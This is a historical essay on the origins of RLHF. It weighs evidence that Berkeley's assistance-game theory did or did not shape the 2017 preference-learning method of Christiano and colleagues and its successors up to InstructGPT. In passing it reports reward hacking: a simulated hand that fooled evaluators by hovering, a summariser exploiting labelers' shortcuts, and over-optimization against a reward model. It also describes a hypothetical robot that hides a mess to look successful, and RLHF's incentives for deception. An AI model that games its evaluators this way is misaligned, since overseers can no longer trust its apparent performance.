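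Russell and Dragan have since co-written *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which describes assistance games as a promising alternative to RLHF that resolves one of its drawbacks, incentives for deceptive behaviour. That description would make little sense if RLHF already had the features of assistance games that matter to Russell, Dragan and their colleagues.

### Reward learning and assistance

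*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, distinguishes reward learning from assistance most carefully. Shah, a DeepMind researcher who has written papers with Russell and Dragan, explained the distinction on the podcast TalkRL. A reward-learning system has one module that works out what the person wants and another that acts on that conclusion. An assistance system merges the two, so its plans can include finding out more about what the person wants.

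His example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. An assistance robot sees that the crust is the same for all three, makes it, waits for Alice to come home, asks her, and adds the filling.

A numerical example shows why a reward-learning robot wouldn't do this. Suppose its learning module puts the chances at 40% for apple, 35% for blueberry and 25% for cherry, and that the right pie is worth 1 and anything else 0. The acting module uses these probabilities to find the plan with the highest average reward, which is to make an apple pie, worth 0.4. A bare crust is worth 0, and the acting module doesn't account for any answer from Alice, so it gains nothing by stopping there. The assistance robot assigns the same probabilities but plans around Alice's answer, so it expects a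 reward of 1 minus any penalty for the delay.

Alternating between steps of learning and steps of acting doesn't fix the problem. Shah said people had often suggested this, so he and his colleagues analysed it to show why it doesn't work. In the pie example, the robot would still add the apples during its first acting phase if it had time, because the two modules don't communicate.

The 2017 loop is a version of this alternation in which the two processes run at the same time. The policy gets no information that its rewards will be revised. Christiano and colleagues treated the revisions as a nuisance and chose an RL algorithm that tolerates them. For an assistance robot, the same revisions would be useful future information, worth taking into account when planning.

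Shah's second example is about which questions a robot should ask. A household robot that only wants to learn Alice's reward function might ask when she likes to have dinner, then where she would want to hide if aliens landed. The second answer would be informative about her preferences, but a robot that also plans would not ask until aliens looked likely. The 2017 program falls between the two. It only asks about clips of what the agent has actually been doing, which excludes aliens, but it favours pairs of clips on which its reward models disagree, whether or not the answer would change what the agent does next. Christiano and colleagues fell short of the ideal, which is to ask whatever has the highest expected value of information. They cited Akrour's group and a 2016 paper by Krueger and colleagues for that ideal, and did not mention Berkeley.

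In one respect, the two approaches don't compete. On TalkRL, Shah distinguished how people train a system from how it then behaves. Learning from human feedback is mostly about training, and his paper was about behaviour. Someone could show judges one robot that guesses that Alice wants apple and another that makes the crust and asks her, then train on their preference for the second. The result might behave like an assistance robot without ever holding an explicit distribution over Alice's tastes. This couldn't arise in the 2017 experiments, because the hopping robots and Atari agents had no human in their environments to ask or help.

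### Why fitting the game shows so little

Even if the 2017 method fit the Berkeley theory perfectly, that would not show that it came from the theory, because almost every alignment method fits. *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018), a survey written at Berkeley, casts every method it reviews as an assistance game. Besides the 2017 method, these include IRL, inverse reward design, imitation learning, debate, and iterated distillation and amplification. In debate, two copies of a model argue and a human picks the winner. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of a model that handles the easier parts, and a new model learns to imitate the result.

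IRL, like the hidden-goal model by Fern's group, is older than the game. Imitation learning doesn't need to infer a reward function, but Carroll includes it by saying the machine copies the human because it assumes copying will earn a high reward.

The definition covers so many cases because it allows any set of actions for either player, any family of reward functions and any prior. CHAI (2020) called its approach "strictly more general than the standard model", meaning the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed, known objective. The game reduces to ordinary RL when the prior puts all its weight on a single θ and the human has nothing to do. An agent that learns Pong from the score on the screen is therefore also an instance of the game, and DeepMind was training such agents in 2013.

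Recasting a method can also make it look more like the theory than it was. The 2017 program fitted point estimates of the reward, and its way of choosing pairs was a crude approximation that sometimes did worse than choosing at random. Carroll, however, describes it as asking about pairs "chosen to be maximally informative" and using the answers to update its belief about the true reward. A reader who knew the method only from the survey would reasonably take it for an application of the Berkeley theory.

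Jeon and colleagues offered a tidier unification in 2020. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice, and to interpret it they need only the set of options the person was choosing from and a rule that turns each option into robot behaviour. They assume the person picks an option with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. For a comparison, the options are the two clips, and for a demonstration, they are all the routes the person could have taken. If someone scolds a robot, the options are what the robot did and what the person had expected it to do. If a robot finds an untrodden carpet beside a worn path, it can treat the state of the carpet as a choice that people made by walking round it.

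Jeon and colleagues call comparisons "perhaps the most obvious exemplar" of their scheme, but they proposed it three years after the 2017 experiments. That timing counts against reading the 2017 method as a product of this way of thinking. They discuss earlier methods under the heading "Looking backward" and acknowledge that some fit only after slight modification. They also trace the exponential choice rule to psychology and economics, including Bradley and Terry, which is where the 2017 researchers found it, so the methods they unified already had sources in common.

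### What a shared framing could still have done

Defenders of the Berkeley account don't need the algorithms to match, because a framing can guide people towards a problem and leave them to find their own methods. Anyone who took up the assistance game in 2017 would have had to do so, since the theory had no algorithm for Atari. The 2016 paper's method handled rewards described by ten numbers on a small grid. As late as 2026, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues, presented the first provably efficient learning algorithms for the repeated version of the game. A missing posterior is what one would expect from engineers who liked the idea but couldn't do the computation.

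This is a good reply, and it defeats any argument that infers "no influence" directly from the missing pieces. But it is hard to say which framing was shared. Christiano and colleagues treat the reward as a latent factor that explains the human's judgements, which does sound like θ. However, IRL, Wilson's queries and the choice models of the 1950s also assume a hidden quantity behind people's choices. The 2017 method lacks the parts that the assistance game added, which are a human who teaches and a machine that plans around what it will learn and so has a reason to accept correction.

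The design choices that most resemble the theory can also be explained without it. Christiano and colleagues took the short clips from Wilson's group, the choice formula from statistics, and the ideal of asking the most valuable question from Akrour's group. Collecting judgements throughout training looks like the most Berkeley-like feature, since it keeps the human involved while the machine learns. They defend it by citing their own Pong experiment and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on the strange behaviour that can follow when the judgements stop.

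The Berkeley theory could still have influenced the choice of problem. Russell's group could have convinced someone, in print or in conversation, that machines should learn their objectives from people, and that person could then have looked for a method in the preference-learning literature. The algorithm would look the same whether or not this happened.

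## What the papers cite, from 2017 to ChatGPT

The algorithm's design doesn't show whether anyone at Berkeley persuaded the 2017 researchers to work on the problem. Their reference list and their comments on the works they cited are separate evidence.

The preprint by Christiano and colleagues has 45 references. By a rough sorting, 21 are to earlier work on learning from people's ratings, rankings or preferences, including a website where users breed pictures to their taste. Russell is an author of three. The count alone doesn't mean much, because a research area with many groups needs more references than one group does. How the paper uses each source matters more.

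### What the 2017 authors wanted each source for

One of the three Russell references is "Should we fear supersmart robots?", a 2016 article in *Scientific American*. Christiano and colleagues cite it in the introduction, along with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, to motivate the work. They next cite the 2000 paper with Ng as an approach to try if demonstrations are available, then rule out IRL for tasks that people can't easily demonstrate. The three sentences on the assistance game are near the end of the related work.

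Christiano and colleagues compare their method with Akrour's and Wilson's in detail. For each, they name what the methods share and then list the differences, down to the number of joints Akrour's robots had and the way Wilson's program produced its runs. People tend to write this way about a method they have built on, or one that a reviewer might accuse them of copying. In their three sentences on the assistance game, Christiano and colleagues don't mention anything they took from it.

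The smaller design choices also have cited sources. Choosing clips by disagreement between reward models is "similar to" the approach in a 2014 paper on robot learning by Daniel and colleagues. The preference for policy gradient methods, which cope with shifting rewards, is based on a 2016 paper by Ho and Ermon. Their method trains a network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and rewards the agent for behaviour that the network classifies as the expert's. Ibarz and colleagues describe this as a form of IRL.

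The list does connect Russell to the 2017 algorithm, though not by the route the Berkeley account usually describes. Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, other researchers rebuilt IRL with neural networks around 2016, and the 2017 team presented its work as part of that trend. Pieter Abbeel, a co-author of the assistance-game paper, also co-wrote one of the deep IRL papers the team cites. He co-developed trust region policy optimization, the RL algorithm that trained the team's simulated robots. Both are Berkeley contributions to the method, but neither depends on a machine being uncertain about what people want.

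The off-switch game is missing from the list, although it had been public for seven months. The omission is weak evidence, since a simulated hopping robot has no off switch to protect. The acknowledgements are slightly stronger evidence. Christiano and colleagues thank nine people for reading drafts, including Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, who had co-written the 2016 paper on score-based IRL. None of the nine had co-written the assistance-game paper.

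### From Atari to ChatGPT

Over the next five years, researchers turned a method for video games into one for chatbots. Most of the changes dealt with practical problems.

Ibarz and colleagues, who call the 2017 paper their "direct predecessor", added an expert's demonstrations to the comparisons. In some experiments they also generated comparisons automatically, by pairing a clip of the expert with a clip of the beginner agent and marking the expert's as better. The combined method beat pure imitation in seven of nine Atari games, and demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. They also dropped the ensemble, which left the reward model with no estimate of its uncertainty.

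In the same month, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out a research programme around the approach, without new experiments. Its main proposal is for tasks that people can't judge unaided, such as writing a novel, where reading every draft would take too long. Agents trained on easier tasks, such as summarising the plot or checking the prose, would help a person judge the novel, and the step could be repeated for harder tasks. The proposal rests on the assumption that judging a result is usually easier than producing it.

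*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, moved the work to language. Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown worked on both this paper and the 2017 one. The team started from a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. A person read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. The reward model scores each continuation, and the predicted chance that the person picks a given one is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has a 48% chance of being picked, against 25% if the person chose at random. With two options, this is the 2017 formula.

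A simulated robot starts out knowing nothing, but GPT-2 could already write, and RL could easily wreck that. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

β × ln(probability of the text under the new model / probability under the original model).

Suppose β is 0.1, the value they used for news summaries. If the original model would write a summary once in a million attempts and the new model writes it once in a thousand, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 1,000, or about 0.69. The best policy under this rule multiplies each text's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. An extra 0.69 of reward makes a text about a thousand times more likely relative to other texts, but a text the original model would never write still has probability zero. On average, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability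 distribution differs from another.

After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model wrote cheerful or descriptive prose that labelers preferred to the original model's 86% to 88% of the time. For summaries, it was trained on 60,000 comparisons, but it mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Labelers preferred its summaries of online posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues didn't count this as a success because they suspected that some labelers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model had learned the labelers' shortcut.

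They also found it hard to collect judgements while the model trained. The software was complicated, a bug in any part stopped everything, and by the time they identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. They recommended collecting judgements in batches between rounds of training. OpenAI's researchers gave up continuous feedback, the most Berkeley-like feature of the 2017 design, because of software and quality-control problems, and did not discuss what this might mean for human oversight.

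Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, adopted batched collection of human feedback and used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. They worked much more closely with labelers, training them, answering their questions in a chat room and dismissing the weakest. They also separated the network that writes from the one that estimates future reward, because updates to the second could damage the first early in training. Summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries.

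"Learning to summarize from human feedback" also describes an experiment that deliberately optimized a policy too far against an earlier reward model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

InstructGPT, the immediate forerunner of ChatGPT, came from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They followed the recipe of the two previous papers but applied it to almost anything a customer might ask:

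1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model trained by RL on about 31,000 further prompts, with the reward model's score as its reward and the KL penalty to hold it back.

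Ranking several answers to one prompt saves reading time, since four answers yield 6 pairwise comparisons and nine yield 36. The loss for each pair is the 2017 one, except that it no longer allows for labelers choosing at random and it uses a single score for the whole answer instead of a sum of predicted rewards over a clip.

RL made the model worse at some standard language tests, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed some of GPT-3's original training into the RL stage, which reversed most of the decline. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For the largest model, the imitation and RL stages together took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

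A month after InstructGPT, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They updated the reward model and the assistant about once a week on fresh judgements, partly restoring the 2017 loop at a slower pace. They collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model into a bad answer and then marked which of two responses was less harmful, as Anthropic's later paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains.

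### Where the Berkeley papers appear

The table covers the assistance game, the off-switch game, inverse reward design and the 2000 paper by Ng and Russell. For comparison, the last column shows whether each paper cites the preference-learning papers by Akrour's or Wilson's group, which did shape the 2017 method.

| Year | Paper | Assistance game | Off-switch game | Inverse reward design | Ng and Russell | Akrour or Wilson |
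|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues (preprint) | Yes | No | Not yet published | Yes | Yes |
| 2018 | Ibarz and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2018 | Leike and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues (related-work section) | No | No | No | No | No |

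The 2018 paper, the only one with every box in its row filled, gives the best evidence for the Berkeley account among these papers. Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, who were half of the 2017 team, wrote it with new co-authors and gave the assistance game its own section. They credit it with "two important insights" that "also motivate our research direction". One is that an agent can pursue a hidden reward function when people can't supply a reward for every action. The other is that a central difficulty of alignment is finding efficient ways for people to tell machines what they want.

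The passage is some evidence that the theory influenced motivation or vocabulary, at least by 2018, but it doesn't support the claim that the theory supplied the method. Leike and colleagues wrote it seventeen months after the 2017 experiments appeared, about a future programme, and it does not say that the insights came from Berkeley. The word "also" fits a group that had reached the same views by another path and recognised them in someone else's theory. Something close to the first insight was already at work in TAMER in 2008.

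The same section explains why they didn't use the theory directly. The designer of an assistance game has to write a prior over reward functions instead of a reward function, and the prior may be no easier to write. Solving the game also requires prescribing how the user should behave, which nobody can do. They add that a user who could observe her own reward function could just give it to the machine. That last objection is a little hasty, because a person can act on preferences she can't write down. The objection about prescribing behaviour is harder to answer, and Hadfield-Menell's own result on mismatched plans supports it.

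The remaining papers have a few weak connections to Berkeley. Stiennon and colleagues cite the 2020 paper by Jeon, Milli and Dragan once, in a list of other kinds of feedback to try. Ouyang and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues as an example of theoretical alignment research, which they contrast with their own tests on real customers.

### How much the silence proves

The empty rows at the bottom don't prove that the theory played no part in modern RLHF. As the last column shows, citations to Akrour and Wilson disappear in the same year as citations to Ng and Russell, even though Akrour and Wilson undoubtedly influenced the 2017 algorithm. Ziegler and colleagues mention a "long history" of learning reward models from people but cite only recent work with deep networks for it. By 2019, they felt free to use the idea without tracing it to anyone.

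Stiennon and colleagues give the 2017 paper, of which Christiano was first author, half a sentence, as part of "a related line of research" on agents in simulated environments. Christiano also led their team, so the brief mention doesn't mean that his earlier work had no influence. They credit their reward modelling to learning to rank, a field that trains search engines to order results, although they use the formula that the 2017 paper traced to Bradley and Terry. Researchers choose what to cite partly by audience, and a paper on summarising text is for people who work on language.

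The two papers from November 2018 are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison, because Leike and Legg co-wrote both. They cite all four Berkeley works in the research programme, but only Ng and Russell in the Atari paper. They plainly knew of the assistance game while writing the Atari paper, but didn't need it to explain an experiment. Even the research programme doesn't always cite the Berkeley works when it discusses their ideas. It suggests that an agent unsure of its reward might defer to a human or fall back on cautious choices, which are the central ideas of the off-switch game and inverse reward design, but the only reference there is to a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs.

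When a paper credits another source for an idea, that is better evidence against the theory's influence than a missing citation. It is still imperfect evidence, as the learning-to-rank example shows. Most of the important additions after 2017 are credited to other sources. Ibarz and colleagues took their method of learning from demonstrations from Hester and colleagues' earlier work on Atari agents. Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty from Jaques and colleagues, who had used it to tune models of music and dialogue, and cited a 2016 study of chatbots in support of batches. None of these sources is part of the Berkeley theory.

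The KL penalty is the most interesting case because reward-learning theory had a relevant method to offer. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the model within the range where the reward model's scores could be trusted. Inverse reward design, published two years earlier, addresses the same problem by planning for the worst of many candidate reward functions, which would have taken a great deal of computation with a language model. Ziegler and colleagues instead kept one reward function and limited how far the model's behaviour could drift, using an existing formula from research on music.

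## What the 2017 authors wrote, and whom they knew, before the experiments

Christiano worked out his ideas in public before the experiments, on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. By "AI control" he meant keeping capable AI systems doing what people want. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from powerful technology, supported the blog. It is an earlier record than a reference list, which shows what researchers chose to credit once the work was done. His essays include most of the plan for the 2017 method and his opinion of the main alternative, which was to infer people's goals from their behaviour.

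### A plan to make human feedback cheaper

In *Efficient feedback*, on the website Arbital, Christiano imagines training a system to answer questions. The usual approach is to train it to reproduce human-written answers. He objects that this treats every answer except the human's as equally wrong. It also makes the system answer as a person would, even when stiff, formulaic wording would be clearer, or when the system should admit it doesn't know something that any person knows. In a long conversation, the system also drifts into situations that the examples don't cover, since users may react to its mistakes in ways they would never react to a person.

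People could instead score the system's own answers, but those answers change as it learns, so people must keep supplying new scores. The scores are also much less useful for training other systems than a database of human answers, which can train any number of them. Christiano proposes training an evaluator, in effect a reward model, to predict the scores people would give, and training the question-answering system against the evaluator while both keep learning.

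He then asks whether the evaluator should learn from absolute scores or from comparisons of several answers. Like Knox and Stone, he expects standards to rise as the system improves, so old scores would go out of date but old comparisons would not. (Christiano and his 2017 co-authors explained their use of comparisons differently, saying that people made them more consistently.) He also suggests asking people only about the cases where their answers would be most informative.

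The essay includes a learned evaluator, training in parallel, comparisons, and selective questions, but not the formula that turns choices into rewards, the short clips, the ensemble, or any experiments. Christiano called the evaluator idea "very straightforward" but suspected that making it work well would be challenging.

He may have reached the idea without drawing on the older literature on learning from ratings and rankings. He describes active learning (choosing the most informative examples to label) as a standard topic in machine learning, but does not say the same of training an evaluator. The only earlier study he names is by Ross and Bagnell, on imitation. He doesn't mention TAMER or the work of Akrour's group, which the 2017 paper does cite.

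Christiano wanted human feedback to be cheap for two reasons, and neither had much to do with reward uncertainty. He thought that methods with more human involvement tended to be safer, so making that involvement cheaper would help them compete with methods that left people out. The expense was also holding up research on AI control. He particularly wanted to make progress on counterfactual oversight, in which a system does what a human operator would have decided if asked, although usually nobody asks. He received a $50,000 grant at Berkeley to study it, which the Future of Life Institute describes in *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023).

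*Human in counterfactual loop*, also on Arbital, gives the example of a program that buys assets. A simple rule, such as buying whatever will be worth more tomorrow, can go wrong if the asset is frozen or the purchase is illegal. A program under counterfactual oversight would instead predict whether a person with time to think would approve each purchase. To learn this, it needs human judgements of the purchases it is actually considering, which take a lot of effort to collect.

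### Which came first

"Efficient feedback" probably predates the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues posted in June 2016. Arbital's copy has no date, but Amodei and colleagues list Christiano's blog as a 2015 publication, which they consulted on 13 June 2016. By then Christiano had also written an essay on "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", his name for RL in which the agent rarely sees its reward. "Efficient feedback" discusses nearly the same problem without using that name, so he probably wrote it before that essay. Late 2015 or early 2016 seems most likely.

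If that dating is right, Christiano can't have got the idea of training against an evaluator from the assistance-game paper. He could still have heard about the theory while Russell's group was developing it, since he was at the same university. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't cite him, so there is no sign that they borrowed from him either.

### Why inferring goals looked hard

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, another essay on Arbital, Christiano describes a machine that observes what its user says and does, infers what the user wants, and tries to bring it about, perhaps while working with the user and asking questions. This is close to the assistance game, though he mentions only inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) by name. He calls the approach "particularly promising", partly because researchers could start building such systems immediately and see whether their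 ability to control AI was keeping up with their ability to build it.

Christiano's doubt was about human error. He considered an easier version of the problem, in which a machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He thought even this version was far from solved.

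Suppose a woman stays up watching videos on 80% of nights and regrets it every morning. Under IRL's exponential model of choice, we would infer that she values videos more than sleep by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 (taking β as 1). Another year of the same behavior would only strengthen this inference. A perfectly accurate model of her behavior would predict the late nights, and a machine that imitated her would repeat them.

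To do better than the person it learns from, the machine needs a theory of which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. Christiano wrote that this theory "isn't an afterthought", because it determines everything the machine does differently from her. He doubted that it would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Ordinary machine learning can't supply it, because data on what people do don't show which actions are errors. He accepted that simple error models had been good enough so far in narrow domains. He thought they might work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

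Asking people for judgements avoids part of this difficulty. If the machine asks the woman in the morning to compare two evenings, she may well choose the one when she went to bed early, and the machine never needs to explain why she stayed up. In "Efficient feedback", Christiano says that imitation gives up the chance to outperform human reviewers. But he doesn't connect the two essays, so it is only a plausible guess that his doubts about IRL led him to comparisons. Comparisons also need an error model, because people make mistakes when they judge as well as when they act. The 2017 method allows for random answers, but this is as simple as the models he had criticised, and it doesn't cover cases where the simulated hand fooled evaluators by hovering in front of the object.

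Christiano's criticism had some effect on people close to Berkeley. Rohin Shah, one of Russell's co-authors, later reprinted Christiano's essay in a series on value learning. In his introduction, Shah concluded from it that a machine can exceed human performance this way only if it understands human biases, which seems very hard even with infinite data. This is evidence that Christiano influenced someone in Russell's circle, and the essays contain no evidence as clear of influence in the other direction.

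### Scarce feedback in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Christiano and Amodei, who wrote the 2017 paper with four others, had already worked together on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. Its section on "scalable oversight" asks how to train an agent on a goal that takes too much effort to check often. For an office-cleaning robot, the real goal might be how happy the user would be after examining the result for a few hours. Training on that directly would take too much of the user's time, so the robot has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

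Amodei and colleagues propose semi-supervised RL as a framework for this, and say in a footnote that the discussion "draws heavily" on an essay by one of them, published on Christiano's blog. The agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes, but the researchers grade it on all of them. Suppose the robot cleans the office 1,000 times and the user inspects it 100 times. The simplest approach is to run ordinary RL on only the 100 inspected attempts, but learning this way is slow. The first method Amodei and colleagues list for using the other 900 as well is to train a model to predict the reward and score those attempts with it. They note that Daniel and colleagues had tried a version with direct human feedback in 2014.

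They also suggest a series of experiments:

1. In a simple control task, such as balancing a pole or swinging up a pendulum, give the agent its reward in a random 10% of episodes.
2. Do the same with Atari games, perhaps letting the agent choose when to ask for its reward.
3. Move to a task with a more complex reward, such as robot locomotion, and have a person supply the rewards directly.

A year later, Christiano, Amodei and their co-authors tested their method on all three kinds of task, with people as judges. Their main change from the 2016 list was to ask for comparisons rather than rewards, an option Christiano had raised in "Efficient feedback". The best evidence about where the 2017 project came from is that two of its authors had already published an outline of it, and had traced the central idea to an essay by one of them.

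In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed using a few slow, careful evaluations to check signals that were easier to collect, but the 2017 method left this out. If a cleaning robot hides a mess under the rug, the user may look pleased, but an inspector who looks under the rug finds the mess, and the robot learns that a pleased look isn't always a sign of a clean office. The 2017 judges spent only seconds on each pair of clips, and no one checked their answers against anything more careful. The method reduced the number of judgements needed but did not correct judgements that were too shallow.

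The Berkeley theory appears in a different section, on side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase while moving a box. That section includes the assistance game among several ideas for making an agent take account of other people's interests. Amodei and colleagues judge that practical systems with a rich enough model to avoid side effects in general are "still a long way away". They discuss reward uncertainty separately, with no reference to Berkeley. They suggest giving the agent a distribution over possible reward functions in which random changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good. If the agent thinks a change has a 70% chance of being worth −1 and a 30% chance of being worth +1, the expected value is −0.4, so it leaves things alone.

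The chapter on scarce feedback doesn't cite the assistance game. The authors plainly knew the theory and discussed it elsewhere in the same paper, so the omission is more informative than most. They seem to have seen the theory as a way to make agents considerate, not as an answer to the problem that the 2017 method went on to address. Russell's group saw the two problems as one, since a robot that asks its user questions is using scarce feedback. A defender of the Berkeley account could make the same argument, but the dispute is about how the 2017 authors saw the problems.

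In January 2017, Christiano still treated IRL as one option among several. His slides *Scalable AI control* (2017) start from whichever AI methods turn out to work and look for an "aligned analog" of each, a version that is safe and almost as efficient, because developers will be tempted to skimp on safety if safe systems are much less efficient. For RL, the key challenge is producing the reward function. He lists imitation learning, expert feedback and IRL as possible ways for an expert to train a weak agent. The agent then helps the expert think longer and make better decisions, which are used to train a stronger agent, and the cycle repeats. Someone who saw the 2017 method as an application of IRL or the assistance game is unlikely to have listed feedback and IRL as alternatives.

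### People who connected the two groups

Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley while he wrote the essays. Open Philanthropy's notes of *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015) list him in the Theory of Computing Group, not Russell's group. According to the podcast AXRP (2021), he finished his PhD in learning theory in 2017 and then worked on alignment at OpenAI. He had already done a minority of his work on *Concrete Problems* as a contractor for Theiss Research and at OpenAI.

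There is better evidence of contact than a shared campus. Amodei and colleagues thank Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the assistance-game paper, for helpful discussions. They also cite work that applies the assistance game to a machine that might stop people from shutting it down, months before Hadfield-Menell and colleagues posted "The Off-Switch Game". So at least some of the group knew what Berkeley was doing before most readers could. Several other people had links to both sides:

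| Person | Link to the Berkeley theory | Link to the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | First author of the assistance-game paper | Discussed *Concrete Problems* with its authors, including Christiano and Amodei |
| Pieter Abbeel | Co-author of the assistance-game paper and a CHAI investigator | Wrote a 2017 imitation-learning paper with Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, which the team cites |
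| Shane Legg | Gave detailed feedback on *Concrete Problems*, which discusses the assistance game | Co-author |
| Owain Evans | Studied how to infer human preferences at an Oxford institute that worked with CHAI | Wrote a 2016 workshop paper with Jan Leike and read a draft of the 2017 paper |

Abbeel is the most direct link between Berkeley and OpenAI, since he helped write the Berkeley theory and also published with one of OpenAI's leading researchers. That joint paper was about imitation, however, and is evidence of a working relationship with OpenAI rather than with Christiano's team. John Schulman is another possible link. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems* while at OpenAI and had earlier developed trust region policy optimization with Abbeel. That algorithm demonstrably passed through this link, but it has nothing to do with human preferences.

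Leike was connected to Russell's group through his co-author Evans, at Oxford. Evans's institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, led a project on value alignment jointly with CHAI, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Leike and Evans wrote a workshop paper with David Krueger and John Salvatier about an agent that has to pay to observe its rewards. This is very close to the problem in *Concrete Problems* of an agent that can ask for its reward only occasionally. They presented the paper at a workshop of NIPS 2016, the conference that also published the assistance game, so members of both groups had a chance to meet there. Ideas from Russell's group could have reached Leike through these contacts, but Christiano had already written about the workshop paper's topic on his blog.

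Together, these links show that the 2017 authors knew the Berkeley theory a year before their experiments appeared, and that some of them had talked with the person who led that work. The evidence that they drew ideas from the theory is much thinner, consisting at most of a paragraph about the assistance game in the chapter on side effects.

### Money from the same sources

The Future of Life Institute funded both Russell and Christiano in 2015. It chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, according to its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Christiano received $50,000, and Russell received $342,727 for a project the institute describes in *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thank the institute for supporting their work on assistance games, and Amodei and colleagues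 state that its grant supported Christiano.

Russell planned to have AI systems infer people's preferences from observation, as people do when they help one another, whereas Christiano proposed that systems act on predictions of what a human operator would have decided. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists both projects under the aim of making machines act in accordance with human values, but groups Russell with Evans as working on better IRL methods and lists Christiano's project separately.

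A common funder could have influenced the two projects without passing any ideas between them. The institute's 2015 programme helped make this a subject that someone could be paid to study, and Christiano wrote the blog with its support. Russell told the institute, for Conn's *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), that work it had funded was already producing "surprising new ideas" about safe AI. Without the grants, both groups might have started later or published less. But Christiano's plan for efficient feedback could not have come from the money, and he had named counterfactual oversight as his subject when he applied.

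Open Philanthropy was also connected to both sides. It contributed to the institute's programme, paid for most of CHAI's launch, and interviewed Christiano in 2015 as part of its investigation of AI risk. Amodei was one of its scientific advisers while he was a researcher at Baidu. The notes of Christiano's interview cover whether a funder should enter the field and how to attract talented researchers, and the summary does not mention learning from feedback. The connection shows that a small number of people were discussing AI risk with one another, so they probably shared the worry that motivated the 2017 paper. It is much weaker evidence of how they chose a method.

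### The readers of the draft

Christiano and colleagues thank nine people for reading drafts, and the names suggest whose opinions they wanted. Pietquin and Piot had co-authored score-based IRL, so they were well placed to judge the algorithm. Laurent Orseau and Victoria Krakovna had also given detailed feedback on *Concrete Problems*, and Krakovna was listed as a contact for the Future of Life Institute when it announced its grants.

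None of the nine readers is among the eight investigators, including Russell, whom Open Philanthropy named when it funded CHAI. That list leaves out students and staff, so some of the readers may still have had positions there. Evans was the reader whose thinking was closest to Berkeley's. In his own Future of Life Institute project, he was trying to infer preferences from people who procrastinate, act on impulse and plan badly. Christiano had described the same difficulty in his essay on goal inference.

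Even if someone from Russell's group read a draft, that would be weak evidence about where the method came from. People usually read drafts after the main experiments are finished, when their comments can improve the explanation or prompt an extra test but come too late to affect what the researchers set out to build.

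## What participants and historians say

The people who read the draft saw experiments that were already finished, so only the authors know why they started them. Christiano has given the fullest explanation. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he defended his decision to work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. ChatGPT had come out two months before the essay, and some readers who worried about AI risk thought RLHF had done more harm than good by making AI more useful and profitable.

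### Christiano's explanation

Christiano dates his basic view to 2015. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people, perhaps with help from AI, rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train the system to take the highly rated actions. He contrasts this with trying to formally specify the human utility function, which would mean writing down everything people value, and with trying to define properties such as "low impact".

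His first post on the subject also dates from 2015, which fits the likely date of "Efficient feedback" and means he was publicly promoting human evaluation before the assistance game appeared in June 2016.

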